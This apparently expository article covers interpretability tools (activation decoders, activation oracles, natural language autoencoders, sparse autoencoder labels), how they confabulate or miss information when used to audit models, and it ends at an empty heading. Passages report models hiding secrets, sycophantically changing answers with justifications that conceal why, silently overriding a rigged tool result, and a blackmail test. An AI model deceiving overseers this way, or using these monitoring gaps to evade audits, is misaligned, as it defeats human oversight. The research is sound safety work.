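# Confabulating activation decoders and misleading sparse autoencoder feature labels

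## What do activation decoders and feature labels claim, and when is a claim false?

A large language model computes with long lists of numbers, and much of what it computes never appears in the text it writes. Interpretability research tries to find out what those numbers represent, and two of its tools describe them in words. An activation decoder is a language model that takes another model's internal numbers as input and writes text about them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the same numbers as a sum of a few parts, called features, and each feature has a short label such as "idioms" or "misspelled words". Researchers use both tools to look for things a model's output does not reveal, such as whether the model has recognised a situation as a safety test. Both tools also produce false findings. A decoder can answer from its own training instead of from the numbers it was given, and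 a label can misstate what its feature encodes.

### One activation

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to each token's vector the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network that works on that vector alone. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The target model is the model whose activations a researcher wants to interpret.

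In an invented example, a target model reads the sentence "The clinic sent him home with a ten-day course of amoxicillin." A researcher copies the activation at the full stop, about halfway up the layers. By then, attention could have carried information from all the earlier words into that vector, but some of it may be missing. The model has to predict what comes next, so the vector may contain something about a fixed period of time but nothing about the drug.

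### How a decoder receives it

The decoder has its own prompt, which contains a placeholder token. The researcher runs the decoder on this prompt, inserts the target model's activation at the placeholder, and lets the decoder continue the text. Methods differ in where they insert the activation and in whether the decoder was trained for the task.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs the target model on a text, takes the vector $h$ at some layer, and applies a mapping $f$, which in the simplest case leaves $h$ unchanged. It then runs a second prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", up to a chosen layer, replaces the vector at X with $f(h)$, and continues the computation from there. The second prompt often runs on the target model itself, but it can run on a larger model from the same family. The method was applied layer by layer to the last token of "Alexander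 the Great". It produced text about Great Britain at first, then about the Great Depression, and only at later layers about Alexander.

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses the same method with a different request. Its prompt has a placeholder where a message would normally be, followed by an instruction to repeat or summarise the previous message. In the main set-up, on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, the placeholder occurs five times, and the activation replaces all five occurrences at layer 3.

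A model that hasn't been trained as a decoder has never processed a middle-layer vector at such an early layer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this a problem of out-of-distribution input, meaning input unlike anything in training, and presents LatentQA as the remedy. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a copy of the target model as the decoder, using 16,732 examples. Each example starts from a prompt that gives the target model a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The decoder receives the resulting layer 15 activations at its own input layer, along with a question about the trait, and learns to give the known answer.

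Activation oracles extend this recipe. An activation oracle is a decoder fine-tuned to answer whatever question a user asks about an activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples: the LatentQA questions, yes-or-no questions about a text (is the sentiment positive?), and a task of predicting the tokens just before or after the activation. The oracle's prompt states the layer number, then has one question mark as a placeholder for each activation, then the question. For the clinic sentence it might read "Layer 18: ? What kind of drug does the text mention?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the target's activation $v_i$ to the vector $h_i$ already at the placeholder:

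$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \cdot \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of $v_i$ and discards its length, and the factor $\|h_i\|$ rescales it to the length of $h_i$. Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracle frequently answers even when its confidence is low, because it isn't trained to express uncertainty.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains an activation without being given a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version developed at the AI company Anthropic. The decoder's prompt is a fixed request to explain a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the embedding of one special token in that prompt (the embedding is the token's vector before the first layer). The decoder writes four or five short snippets, and a second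 model's attempt to rebuild the activation from them supplies the training signal.

Many papers use the word "verbalizer" for all of these decoders. In each of them, a full language model turns the vector into words, and its weights still contain everything it learned about clinics and drugs.

### How a feature gets its label

The SAE does something much simpler to the vector. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the usual form. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, and a decoder (here only a matrix, with no language model involved) turns $f$ back into an approximation of $x$:

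$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry $f_i$ is the strength of one feature on this token. The matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the feature's direction, so $\hat{x}$ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. An SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features.

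Without a further constraint the SAE could use all of them at once, and the sum would be no easier to read than the activation. Training therefore balances accuracy against sparsity. A common choice is to minimise

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

where the second term charges for every unit of strength and $\lambda$ sets the price. Under such a constraint usually fewer than 1% of the features are active on a given input. As *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application of the method to language models, points out, the training needs only unlabelled activations. That is a practical advantage, and it also means that no step of the training says what any feature stands for.

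A separate pipeline writes the feature labels after the SAE is trained. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described a typical one in 2024. A researcher runs a large amount of text through the target model and the SAE, records where and how strongly each feature is active, and picks out the passages with the highest strengths, called the top-activating examples. The pipeline marks the active tokens in those passages and prompts a language model to describe what they share. In EleutherAI's illustration, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which suggest that the feature responds to idioms. The researcher then stores the description next to the feature's number, and anyone who later sees the feature active also sees that description.

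People can write labels too, but there are far too many features to label by hand. EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open-source language model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open pipeline that automates the labelling and scores the labels by testing them against other text.

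A feature's strength and its label are separate, though they are easy to confuse because software displays them side by side. Once training has set the weights, the same activation always gives the same strength. The label appears in neither equation, so deleting every label in the database would not change what the SAE computes. The feature doesn't determine its label either. Kim and colleagues note that different language models often write contradictory explanations of the same feature, and that there is no ground truth to settle which is right.

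Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a decoder could perform inference beyond what the activation encodes, whereas SAEs are simple operations that "presumably have less capacity to hallucinate". That seems right about how strongly features activate, but it does not apply to the labels, because a language model wrote most of those too, before it could have seen the text being examined.

### What a claim can be true of

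If a tool reports "antibiotic" for the clinic sentence, the report could be a claim about the input text, the information in the activation, or what the target model does with that information. It can be true under one reading and false under another.

A case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how these claims differ. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The claim that the tool returned 492 is about the text, and anyone can confirm it from the transcript. The claim that the model's activations encoded 491 before the tool ran is about information in activations. The claim that the model took its answer from this earlier calculation rather than from the tool is about what the model did, and it could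 be false even if the other two were true. The NLA's explanations suggested all three. The researchers checked the third using attribution graphs, which estimate the causal effect of SAE features on an output, and found that the model had drawn on both numbers but more strongly on its own.

Claims about the text are the easiest to check. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model split NLA explanations into single claims and mark each one as supported by the source text, contradicted by it, or neither. One source gave a singer's stage name as Jonn Hart and his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave three names, none of them his. Lek and colleagues note that they measure whether the source supports an explanation, not whether the explanation describes the model's internal computation.

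It is harder to say what an activation contains. Roughly, an activation contains a piece of information if some procedure can recover it from the vector without bringing it in from elsewhere. The last condition is the difficult one. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after patching can add to what the vector held, so a correct description does not guarantee that the activation stored all of it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, SelfIE might describe a vector as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" when the vector held only Mount Everest and the decoder added the rest. To separate what the vector held from what the decoder added, they score each word by how much its probability rises when the activation is in place.

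A decoder can also add an inference of its own, which is harder to notice. Anthropic's plain-language account of activation oracles describes a hypothetical target model whose activation encodes several facts about a user, but which has not concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might combine those facts and answer "Irish". A researcher who then wrote that the target model believed its user to be Irish would be wrong, because only the oracle drew that conclusion.

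Observation alone can't establish what the model does with its information, so the usual test is an intervention. Steering adds a direction to the target model's activations, or subtracts it, to see how the output changes. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists two ways to interpret an SAE feature: by the inputs that activate it most and by interventions along its direction. The labelling pipeline described above mostly relies on the inputs, so its labels are primarily claims about text, even when people read them as claims about the model's reasoning.

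Researchers can already read the input text, so they want a decoder to give them what Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call privileged information, meaning information available from the target model's internals but not from its input text or by prompting it. Karvonen and colleagues tested for something close to this with models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The word was not in the prompt, and their oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. So a decoder can report information that is not in the input text, though not very reliably.

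A decoder can also produce a correct answer in two ways that reveal nothing new about the target model. In text inversion, the decoder recovers the input text from the activation and answers from that text, so the researcher learns only what the prompt said. The decoder can also rely on its training prior, which is the answer it would give from its training and the question alone, without a usable activation. For many questions, the prior is a good guess. Li and colleagues found that decoders often report their own knowledge instead of the target model's.

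### When both tools are wrong about the same sentence

In the clinic example, let's say the activation at the full stop has lost the drug and kept only the idea of something that runs for a fixed period. The researcher asks an activation oracle what kind of drug the text mentions, and it answers "an antibiotic". Amoxicillin is an antibiotic, so anyone who checks the answer against the sentence will mark it correct. But the oracle gives the same answer for an activation taken from a sentence about a garden fence. The question presupposes a drug, and this oracle tends to answer it with "an antibiotic", so the answer was a guess even though it is true of the text.

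SAE feature 4,112 is active on the same vector, at a modest strength, and its label is "antibiotic prescriptions". The language model that wrote the label was given only the twenty passages on which the feature is strongest, and all twenty were antibiotic prescriptions. Passages further down the list mention a six-week pottery class, a thirty-day free trial and a two-year lease. The feature responds to fixed lengths of time, which prescriptions state especially emphatically. The label fits all twenty examples and even seems to fit the clinic sentence, but there the feature was responding to the ten days.

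The two reports are consistent with each other and with the text, but the activation contains nothing about a drug. A researcher could understandably mistake this consistency for confirmation.

### False discovery and omission

A false discovery is a reported finding about the target model that is not true. With a decoder, the source is usually confabulation, in which the decoder adds a claim that the activation does not support. "An antibiotic" was one such claim. An explanation of several sentences can mix confabulated claims with sound ones, so it makes more sense to count claims than explanations. A false discovery can also occur when the decoder is accurate, if someone mistakes a true statement about the text for a finding about what the model believes or intends.

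With an SAE, the false discovery comes from interpreting a feature's activity using a label that misstates what the feature encodes. Nobody would notice the error on the clinic sentence, but on the free trial sentence, the same label would lead a researcher to report that the model was representing antibiotics when it was processing a software advertisement. A held-out activation test is meant to catch this by checking whether a label predicts where the feature is active on text that wasn't used to write the label. Kim and colleagues distinguish two causes of the error. The language model that wrote the label may have missed a real pattern, as with feature 4,112, or the feature may be active on unrelated passages. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept.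 Any label that names a single concept will be false of a feature that doesn't meet this definition.

A decoder's claim can be true of an activation without depending on it. Suppose the activation had still encoded the drug, but the oracle had answered from patterns learned in training rather than from the activation. Its claim would be true, so it would not be a false discovery, but the researcher would have no more reason to believe it than before. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tests truth and dependence separately, with one check for sensitivity to the activation and another for obvious confabulation given the context.

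The opposite failure is omission, where the tool does not report something that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can report, since a concept can be present in the activation but missing from the answer. Sometimes the omission is due only to the choice of tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on fifty randomly chosen tokens from each response in a test of whether Claude would blackmail someone. The NLA's explanations indicated awareness of the test less often than the model's own written output did. The passages that stated the suspicion were short, and the sample mostly missed them, though even the explanations for tokens right next to those passages did not mention it. An SAE omits whatever is in the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, along with any concept for which training produced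 no feature.

There is a tradeoff between false claims and omissions. An oracle that always answers will rarely omit something it could have read from the activations, but it will guess when there was nothing to read. Similarly, the label "medical text" is hard to refute but leaves out most of what a researcher would want to know, while "antibiotic prescriptions" is more informative but more likely to be wrong. A low rate of false discoveries is therefore not enough to show that a decoder is good, because a decoder that never answered would have a rate of zero.

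## Why do question-answering decoders report their own knowledge?

A question-answering decoder can draw its answer from the activation, or from the question and whatever its weights associate with that question. In the clinic example, the question about a drug was enough to produce "an antibiotic", and the activation contributed nothing. In most real cases both sources contribute, and the answer does not show how much came from each.

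### Prior times evidence

Bayes' rule gives a simple model of how the two sources combine. Let $q$ be the question, $v$ the activation, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ two possible answers. Then

$$\frac{P(a_1 \mid q, v)}{P(a_2 \mid q, v)} = \frac{P(a_1 \mid q)}{P(a_2 \mid q)} \times \frac{P(v \mid a_1, q)}{P(v \mid a_2, q)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the training prior, written as odds. The second is the evidence, meaning how much more likely this activation would be if $a_1$ were the right answer than if $a_2$ were.

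Suppose a developer fine-tunes a target model on an invented biography in which a man called Kenji Mori comes from Brazil. A researcher takes an activation from this model and asks a decoder, "Which country is Kenji Mori from?" The decoder's training did not include the biography, but it did include a great many Japanese people called Kenji, so the prior odds are 14 to 1 for "Japan" over "Brazil". The activation contains a trace of the biography and favours "Brazil" by 5 to 1. The combined odds for "Japan" are

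$$\frac{14}{1} \times \frac{1}{5} = 2.8$$

and the decoder, if it gives its most probable answer, still answers "Japan". If these are the only two candidates, the activation has raised the probability of "Brazil" from about 7% to 26%. That is a large change, and none of it appears in the answer. Only evidence stronger than 14 to 1 would have changed it. A researcher who had tested the decoder on Japanese people called Kenji would have found it very accurate.

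This is an idealisation, since a trained network doesn't explicitly multiply a prior by a likelihood and may not represent either number. The training objective still gives a reason to expect similar behaviour. Fine-tuning raises the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct answer, and over many examples the best strategy is to combine the evidence in the activation with how often each answer is correct. When an activation doesn't favour any answer, the best-scoring output is the prior. But this argument only covers activations like those in training. If the activations come from a model that was fine-tuned after the decoder was trained, the decoder may underweight the evidence or miss it altogether, and its answer then depends almost entirely on the prior.

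The wording of a question is part of $q$, so a researcher can also shift the prior by accident. Li and colleagues gave a LatentQA decoder the activations from a text about a New Zealand fifty-cent coin and asked for the official currency. When they added that it must be the shekel, the decoder answered that it was "indeed the Shekel". When they used activations from the same text but suggested more tentatively that it was perhaps the forint, the decoder correctly named the New Zealand dollar.

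### Answering without the activation

Earlier papers had tested decoders on a benchmark that pairs a short text with a question about something the text mentions, such as which currency a country uses, which company makes a product or which sport an athlete plays. Li and colleagues checked whether this benchmark requires activations. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, as both target and decoder. For comparison, they gave the same model the text and the question directly, with no activation. They counted an output as correct if the answer appeared in its first 20 tokens.

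The text-only model and the LatentQA decoder each averaged 0.64 over six categories, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On a second model, Ministral 8B, the text-only version scored 0.68, compared with 0.61 for LatentQA and 0.27 for Patchscopes. If anything, the Patchscopes figures are too high, because that method inserted each activation at every layer of the decoder in turn, and the scoring gave credit if any of the resulting outputs contained the answer.

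These results show that we can't infer from a high score on this benchmark that a decoder has access to the target model's knowledge. The decoder still needed the activation to find out which country or athlete the text was about, but it didn't need anything the target model had added to the text.

Li and colleagues tested whether a decoder could recover enough of the text to work this way by training an inversion model on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a text from its layer 15 activations. With the activations from every token, the model's reconstructions were close to verbatim, and it reproduced "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" exactly. With only the last token's activation, a smaller inversion model returned "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". It kept the sentence's general structure but named the wrong stadium, which is roughly what one would expect if the activation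 encoded the idea of a sports ground and the model filled in a famous one.

The researchers then gave these reconstructions, with the questions, to an ordinary Llama model that received no activations. It matched or beat the LatentQA decoder in four of the six categories when it used the full reconstructions. It beat Patchscopes in three categories and lost in three when it used the single-token ones. Text inversion followed by ordinary question answering could therefore account for all of the LatentQA score and much of the Patchscopes score. The experiment doesn't show whether the decoders actually work this way, but a researcher who wants to claim privileged information needs a test that this method fails.

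### Invented people

Such a test needs a target model and a decoder that would give different answers. Li and colleagues built one called PersonaQA, with 72 invented people who each have a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the target model on 500 short biographies and interviews per person but did not show these to the decoder. They then ran the target on "My name is" followed by a person's name, and had the decoder state each attribute from the resulting activations.

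PersonaQA has three versions. In the original, the attributes suit the name: Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. PersonaQA-Shuffled redistributes the attributes, so he comes from France and likes skiing. PersonaQA-Fantasy invents both names and attributes, such as Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball. With Llama as both models, accuracy on the country question was as follows:

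| Facts the target learned | Facts used for scoring | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Shuffled | Original | not reported | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Fantasy | Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The third row shows that the top row is not a success for LatentQA, even though LatentQA doubles the text-only score there. In the third row, the target had learned the shuffled countries, but the decoder's answers matched the original countries 94% of the time, and the target had never learned that pairing of names and countries. The question template contained no name, so the decoder must have recovered something of the name from the activations and then supplied the country that the name suggests. This combination of text inversion and the decoder's own associations gave answers that were wrong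 about the target model in almost every case.

Shuffling removes the link between a name and its attributes, but a decoder can still guess correctly because some answers are common. Patchscopes scored 0.24 on the favourite sport and 0.27 on the board game. To test whether guessing could explain these scores, Li and colleagues prompted a plain Llama model with no activations, as many times as Patchscopes had produced outputs, and again gave credit for any correct answer. The model scored 0.19 on both, so these apparent exceptions were probably lucky guesses.

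The Fantasy version also prevents lucky guesses, since ordinary training text does not mention Veloria. LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes. The target had learned the facts reasonably well. When it completed sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", it gave the right country 86% of the time, and its accuracy on its worst attribute, the board game, was 50%. So a decoder can't simply read off whatever the target has learned. The result doesn't show that the decoder ignored evidence in the activation, because the prior probability of an answer like "Veloria" is so close to zero that even strong evidence might not have been enough.

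In a more direct, reverse test, Li and colleagues trained a decoder on an enlarged Fantasy dataset and gave it activations from a plain Llama model that had learned none of it. A decoder that reported only what the target model had learned would score zero. The LatentQA decoder scored between 0.12 and 0.45 depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. The enlarged dataset has at most ten possible answers per attribute, so some of the correct answers must be luck. But even a lucky answer is a false discovery if a researcher reports it as something the target had learned.

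### How far these results reach

The experiments used 8-billion-parameter models, and most of the experiments asked questions with short factual answers. Larger decoders might read activations better, or they might have stronger priors. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a related task, identifying a person over several layers, but they didn't test a model as large as current commercial ones. They trained their decoder with the older LatentQA recipe, on far fewer examples than are used to train an activation oracle.

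The activations may not have contained much information about the attributes. To check, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier with no world knowledge that predicts an attribute directly from an activation. They tested it on 40 people from the enlarged Fantasy dataset whose activations it had not trained on. Averaged over the six attributes, the probe was right about 25% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten answers. A LatentQA decoder that had learned about other people in the same fantasy world scored 24%. The probe's low accuracy suggests that some of the decoder's failures come from a lack of information in the activations, rather than from ignoring information that is there. The target model itself could complete only 20% of the country sentences in this dataset, so there was little to find for that attribute.

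The same comparison complicates Li and colleagues' suggestion that a decoder may need to share the target's training data, because accurate decoding could reflect overlapping knowledge. This decoder had not trained on the 40 test people, so it can't have remembered their attributes. Training on the fantasy world may have helped mainly by teaching the decoder its vocabulary, which would raise the prior of "Veloria" from almost zero to a level high enough for evidence to affect the answer. That kind of overlap would be less damaging, but requiring it would still be impractical, since an auditor rarely knows which unusual facts a model has learned.

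### Public oracles on safety questions

Activation oracles have a much larger and more varied training set, so they might do better. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports tests of the publicly released oracles for Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. The researchers asked questions an auditor might ask about a model reasoning through a problem.

Many of the answers were too vague to be wrong. In one set of 77 answers about mathematics, physics and logic problems, a language model acting as judge classed about half of the answers as vague or generic. When the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently invented them. In one case, the target model was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, and the oracle described arrangements of the letters in BANANA, a standard textbook exercise on permutations. The activation may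 well have conveyed the general topic, and the decoder may have supplied the most familiar example of it.

Text inversion made the correct answers hard to interpret, so the researchers ran three tasks on which it could not help. The oracles performed at or near chance on all three.

In the arithmetic task, an oracle had to predict the target's answer before the target had written any of it. It gave the same few numbers regardless of the problem, and "10" and "12" came up every time, even when the answer was −8,369.

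In the sycophancy task, the target changed its answer to agree with the user's stated preference, then wrote a justification that never mentioned the user. The oracle could not reliably distinguish this reasoning from reasoning in which the target had not changed its answer.

The last of the three used puzzles with a crucial piece of information missing. The researchers found 54 stretches of text that the target had written word for word both when a puzzle was complete and when it was not. The activations could still differ because the earlier context did. In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on both.

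The oracles did better when asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of their answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers removed those that a language model could give from the preceding text alone. In a follow-up, the researchers edited an earlier step to change the reason for backtracking without changing the words at the probed tokens. When the oracles updated their answers correctly, they mostly restated a nearby keyword, which casts doubt on some of the successes. In one problem, the researchers replaced an algebraic check of $17 \times 23$ with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed accordingly, but the phrase "units digit" was right next to the tokens whose activations it received.

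A case study on censorship resembles a real-world version of the PersonaQA reverse test. Qwen3 models often refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and the researchers hoped an oracle could extract the information missing from the target's answers. But the oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen3, so it has learned the same facts. On some prompts, its answers revealed more without the target's activations than with them, perhaps because fine-tuning had weakened its own tendency to refuse. An auditor who saw only the answers could have mistaken them for the target's hidden knowledge.

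### What the training examples reward

The released oracles follow the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues. Its one million training examples consist of 600,000 token-prediction examples, 336,000 yes-or-no questions and only 64,000 LatentQA questions.

The largest group rewards text inversion directly, since half of its examples require the oracle to write out the preceding tokens. The yes-or-no questions reward it less directly, but an oracle that has recovered the text can usually answer them. Karvonen and colleagues used a single activation in two-thirds of these examples because longer sequences make inversion easy.

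Some of the yes-or-no questions also reward the oracle for using its own knowledge. One example in the dataset gives the target the sentence "The city of Paris is in Italy" and asks the oracle whether it is true. The oracle could answer correctly by reading the target's representation of truth, or by recovering the sentence and checking it against its own knowledge of geography. Training rewards both methods equally. All the training activations come from the original model, before any fine-tuning, and the oracle typically starts as a copy of that model, so both have learned the same things about Paris. An oracle that always substituted its own knowledge would lose almost no accuracy until someone applied it to a model that had learned something else.

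The remaining 6% of the mix resembles how auditors use an oracle. These examples reward conversational answers about tone and personality, and a general answer is often enough. *Building Better Activation Oracles* also argues that many LatentQA questions are about details that the activations don't preserve. If so, the oracle has to guess to score well, and it gives a specific answer to a specific question even when the activation is uninformative. In its account of the method, Anthropic acknowledges that in the worst case oracles "might confabulate plausible guesses".

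### Secrets that no prompt contains

The best evidence that oracles do more than repeat text and guess comes from the secrets that Karvonen and colleagues tested. Their oracle named the secret word only 21% of the time, but the test used twenty models, each with a different word. An oracle that always gave the same word would be right for one model in twenty, or 5%. Text inversion would not help either, because the prompt only asked for the word. Most of the correct answers must therefore have depended on the activations.

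The result was stronger for models that had learned to treat the user as male, or as female, while denying that they knew the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender about 97% of the time. A third group of models followed hidden instructions that arrived in encoded form. The oracle scored 59% on these models, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Anthropic notes that prompting the target model could also make it reveal those secrets, and this worked better than the oracle.

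Karvonen and colleagues also gave an oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's on the same prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The oracle had never trained on such differences, and because both models read the same text, most of what inversion could recover should cancel out. The oracle's descriptions still helped an auditing agent identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, about as well as a specialised method did.

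They also tested PersonaQA, using their own shuffled version with 100 people because the original data were not public. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained decoder to about 14% with the full training mix, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, reached 35%. These results are better than those Li and colleagues got with LatentQA on shuffled attributes, though the datasets differ. They are harder to interpret than they look because an untrained decoder is a weak baseline. Training also teaches a model to give short answers of the right type, which alone would produce more lucky guesses. A trained oracle with no activation would have been a better comparison.

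Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their target models may not have encoded the facts robustly. The models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. The Llama and Qwen oracles did better on the yes-or-no questions than the target models themselves. The researchers attribute this to the oracles having access to information that the targets struggled to use. Shuffling had made the usual associations unhelpful, so if this explanation is right, it counts against the view that these oracles only report their own knowledge.

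Separating the prior from the evidence makes the two groups' results easier to reconcile. A model with a single secret probably uses it in nearly every reply, so the secret leaves a strong trace in the activations. A single fact about one person in a hundred leaves a much weaker trace. The priors also differ. "What is the secret word?" has no obvious answer, so the prior is spread over thousands of words, and moderate evidence can make one of them the most likely answer. For "Which country is Mohammad Aziz from?", the evidence has to outweigh an obvious guess. If this explanation is correct, an oracle is least trustworthy when it gives the answer anyone would have guessed. Karvonen and colleagues caution that their narrow fine-tunes are cleaner than anything an auditor is likely to encounter in a real system.

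### Later oracles

In some of the failures on safety questions, the decoder picked up relevant information from the activation, but its answer didn't reflect it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* re-examined sycophancy detection and found that the Qwen oracle tended to answer "No" whatever the activation. Its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. But in 83% of pairs of one sycophantic and one ordinary example, it gave "Yes" a higher probability for the sycophantic one. As in the Kenji Mori case, the activation changed the probabilities, but not by enough to change the answer.

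The same project replaced the LatentQA training questions with ones generated by a language model, which split the target's written reasoning at some point and wrote a question about the part that came after. The question had to be hard to answer from the earlier text, so that inversion would not help, but plausibly answerable from the activations. The researchers also trained on the target's own writing, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength at which the activation enters the oracle.

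The resulting oracles were much less vague and hallucinated somewhat less. The stronger injection alone raised the score on a hallucination test from 79% to 85% (higher is better). The oracles could extract only marginally more information, though the researchers were not entirely confident in their evaluations. For example, an oracle may be unable to extract the fact that information is missing, because the target doesn't represent that fact.

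They had less success using a language model as a judge. It rated the oracle's answers for accuracy, specificity and insight, but training the oracle on these ratings produced no significant gains. The judge struggled to recognise good answers, which is unsurprising because nobody knows the correct answer for an ordinary activation. The original recipe avoided this problem by asking about the text, where the answers are known, and so rewarded inversion. An NLA can be trained without known answers because its training signal comes from rebuilding the activation.

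## Does training a decoder to rebuild the activation stop it from inventing details?

NLAs still make many false claims about the text behind an activation, even though their reward depends on how well a second model can rebuild the activation from the description. Made-up details seem unlikely to help with rebuilding, but longer training on this reward doesn't seem to make false claims rarer.

### How an NLA learns

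Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build the decoder and a second model, the reconstructor, from copies of the target model. The decoder receives the activation $h$ and writes an explanation $z$. The reconstructor, which stops at the layer $h$ came from, receives $z$ inside a fixed prompt. A learned linear map (plus a constant) then turns the reconstructor's vector at the last token into $\hat{h}(z)$, an estimate of $h$. The reconstructor receives neither the input text nor $h$.

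The method scales every activation to length 1 and trains both models to minimise the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}(z)\|_2^2$$

To judge the result, researchers compare this error with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

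so a reconstructor that always returns the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Untrained copies of the target model write nonsense about the activations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The decoder learns to write this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary. The warm start alone brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4.

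The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the decoder generates several explanations of each activation, and each explanation receives a reward of $-\|h-\hat{h}(z)\|_2^2$. Training makes the explanations that score higher than others in their group more probable. At the same time, the reconstructor is trained on the new explanations by ordinary regression. By the end of training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

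The reward does not require readable English, and in early runs without a warm start, some decoders produced garbled text while the FVE went up. To keep the text readable, the method relies on a warm start and a penalty that keeps the decoder's writing close to its initial style. To check whether the two models had developed a hidden code, the researchers tried paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling the snippets and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

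### Two reasons to expect fewer inventions

Suppose an NLA's decoder mentions amoxicillin for the clinic sentence, although the activation no longer encodes the drug. If the reconstructor treats the word as accurate, its estimate will move towards activations from texts about antibiotics and away from $h$, which lowers the decoder's reward. Over many examples, the decoder should learn to leave out details that the activation doesn't support.

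The other reason is that an NLA isn't given a question that could suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues illustrate this with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the model replied in it. Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations kept mentioning the language the model was about to use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. If they had asked an activation oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, it could have answered yes because the question suggested it.

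This argument is persuasive about the Russian case, where nobody had suggested the idea to the decoder. But removing the question doesn't remove the training prior. A decoder writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so its own opening words have much the same effect as a leading question. Once it has written that a text concerns Korea's Joseon dynasty, for example, a king's name becomes a likely continuation, and the decoder has to choose one.

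The warm start may make this worse. Claude wrote the summaries with the whole text available, and was prompted to be specific and to include examples from the text where relevant. The decoder was then trained to imitate those summaries from a single vector. This encouraged it to produce names and quotations whether or not the vector contained them, much as happens when an oracle is trained on questions about details that the activation has lost.

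### Themes, names and quotations

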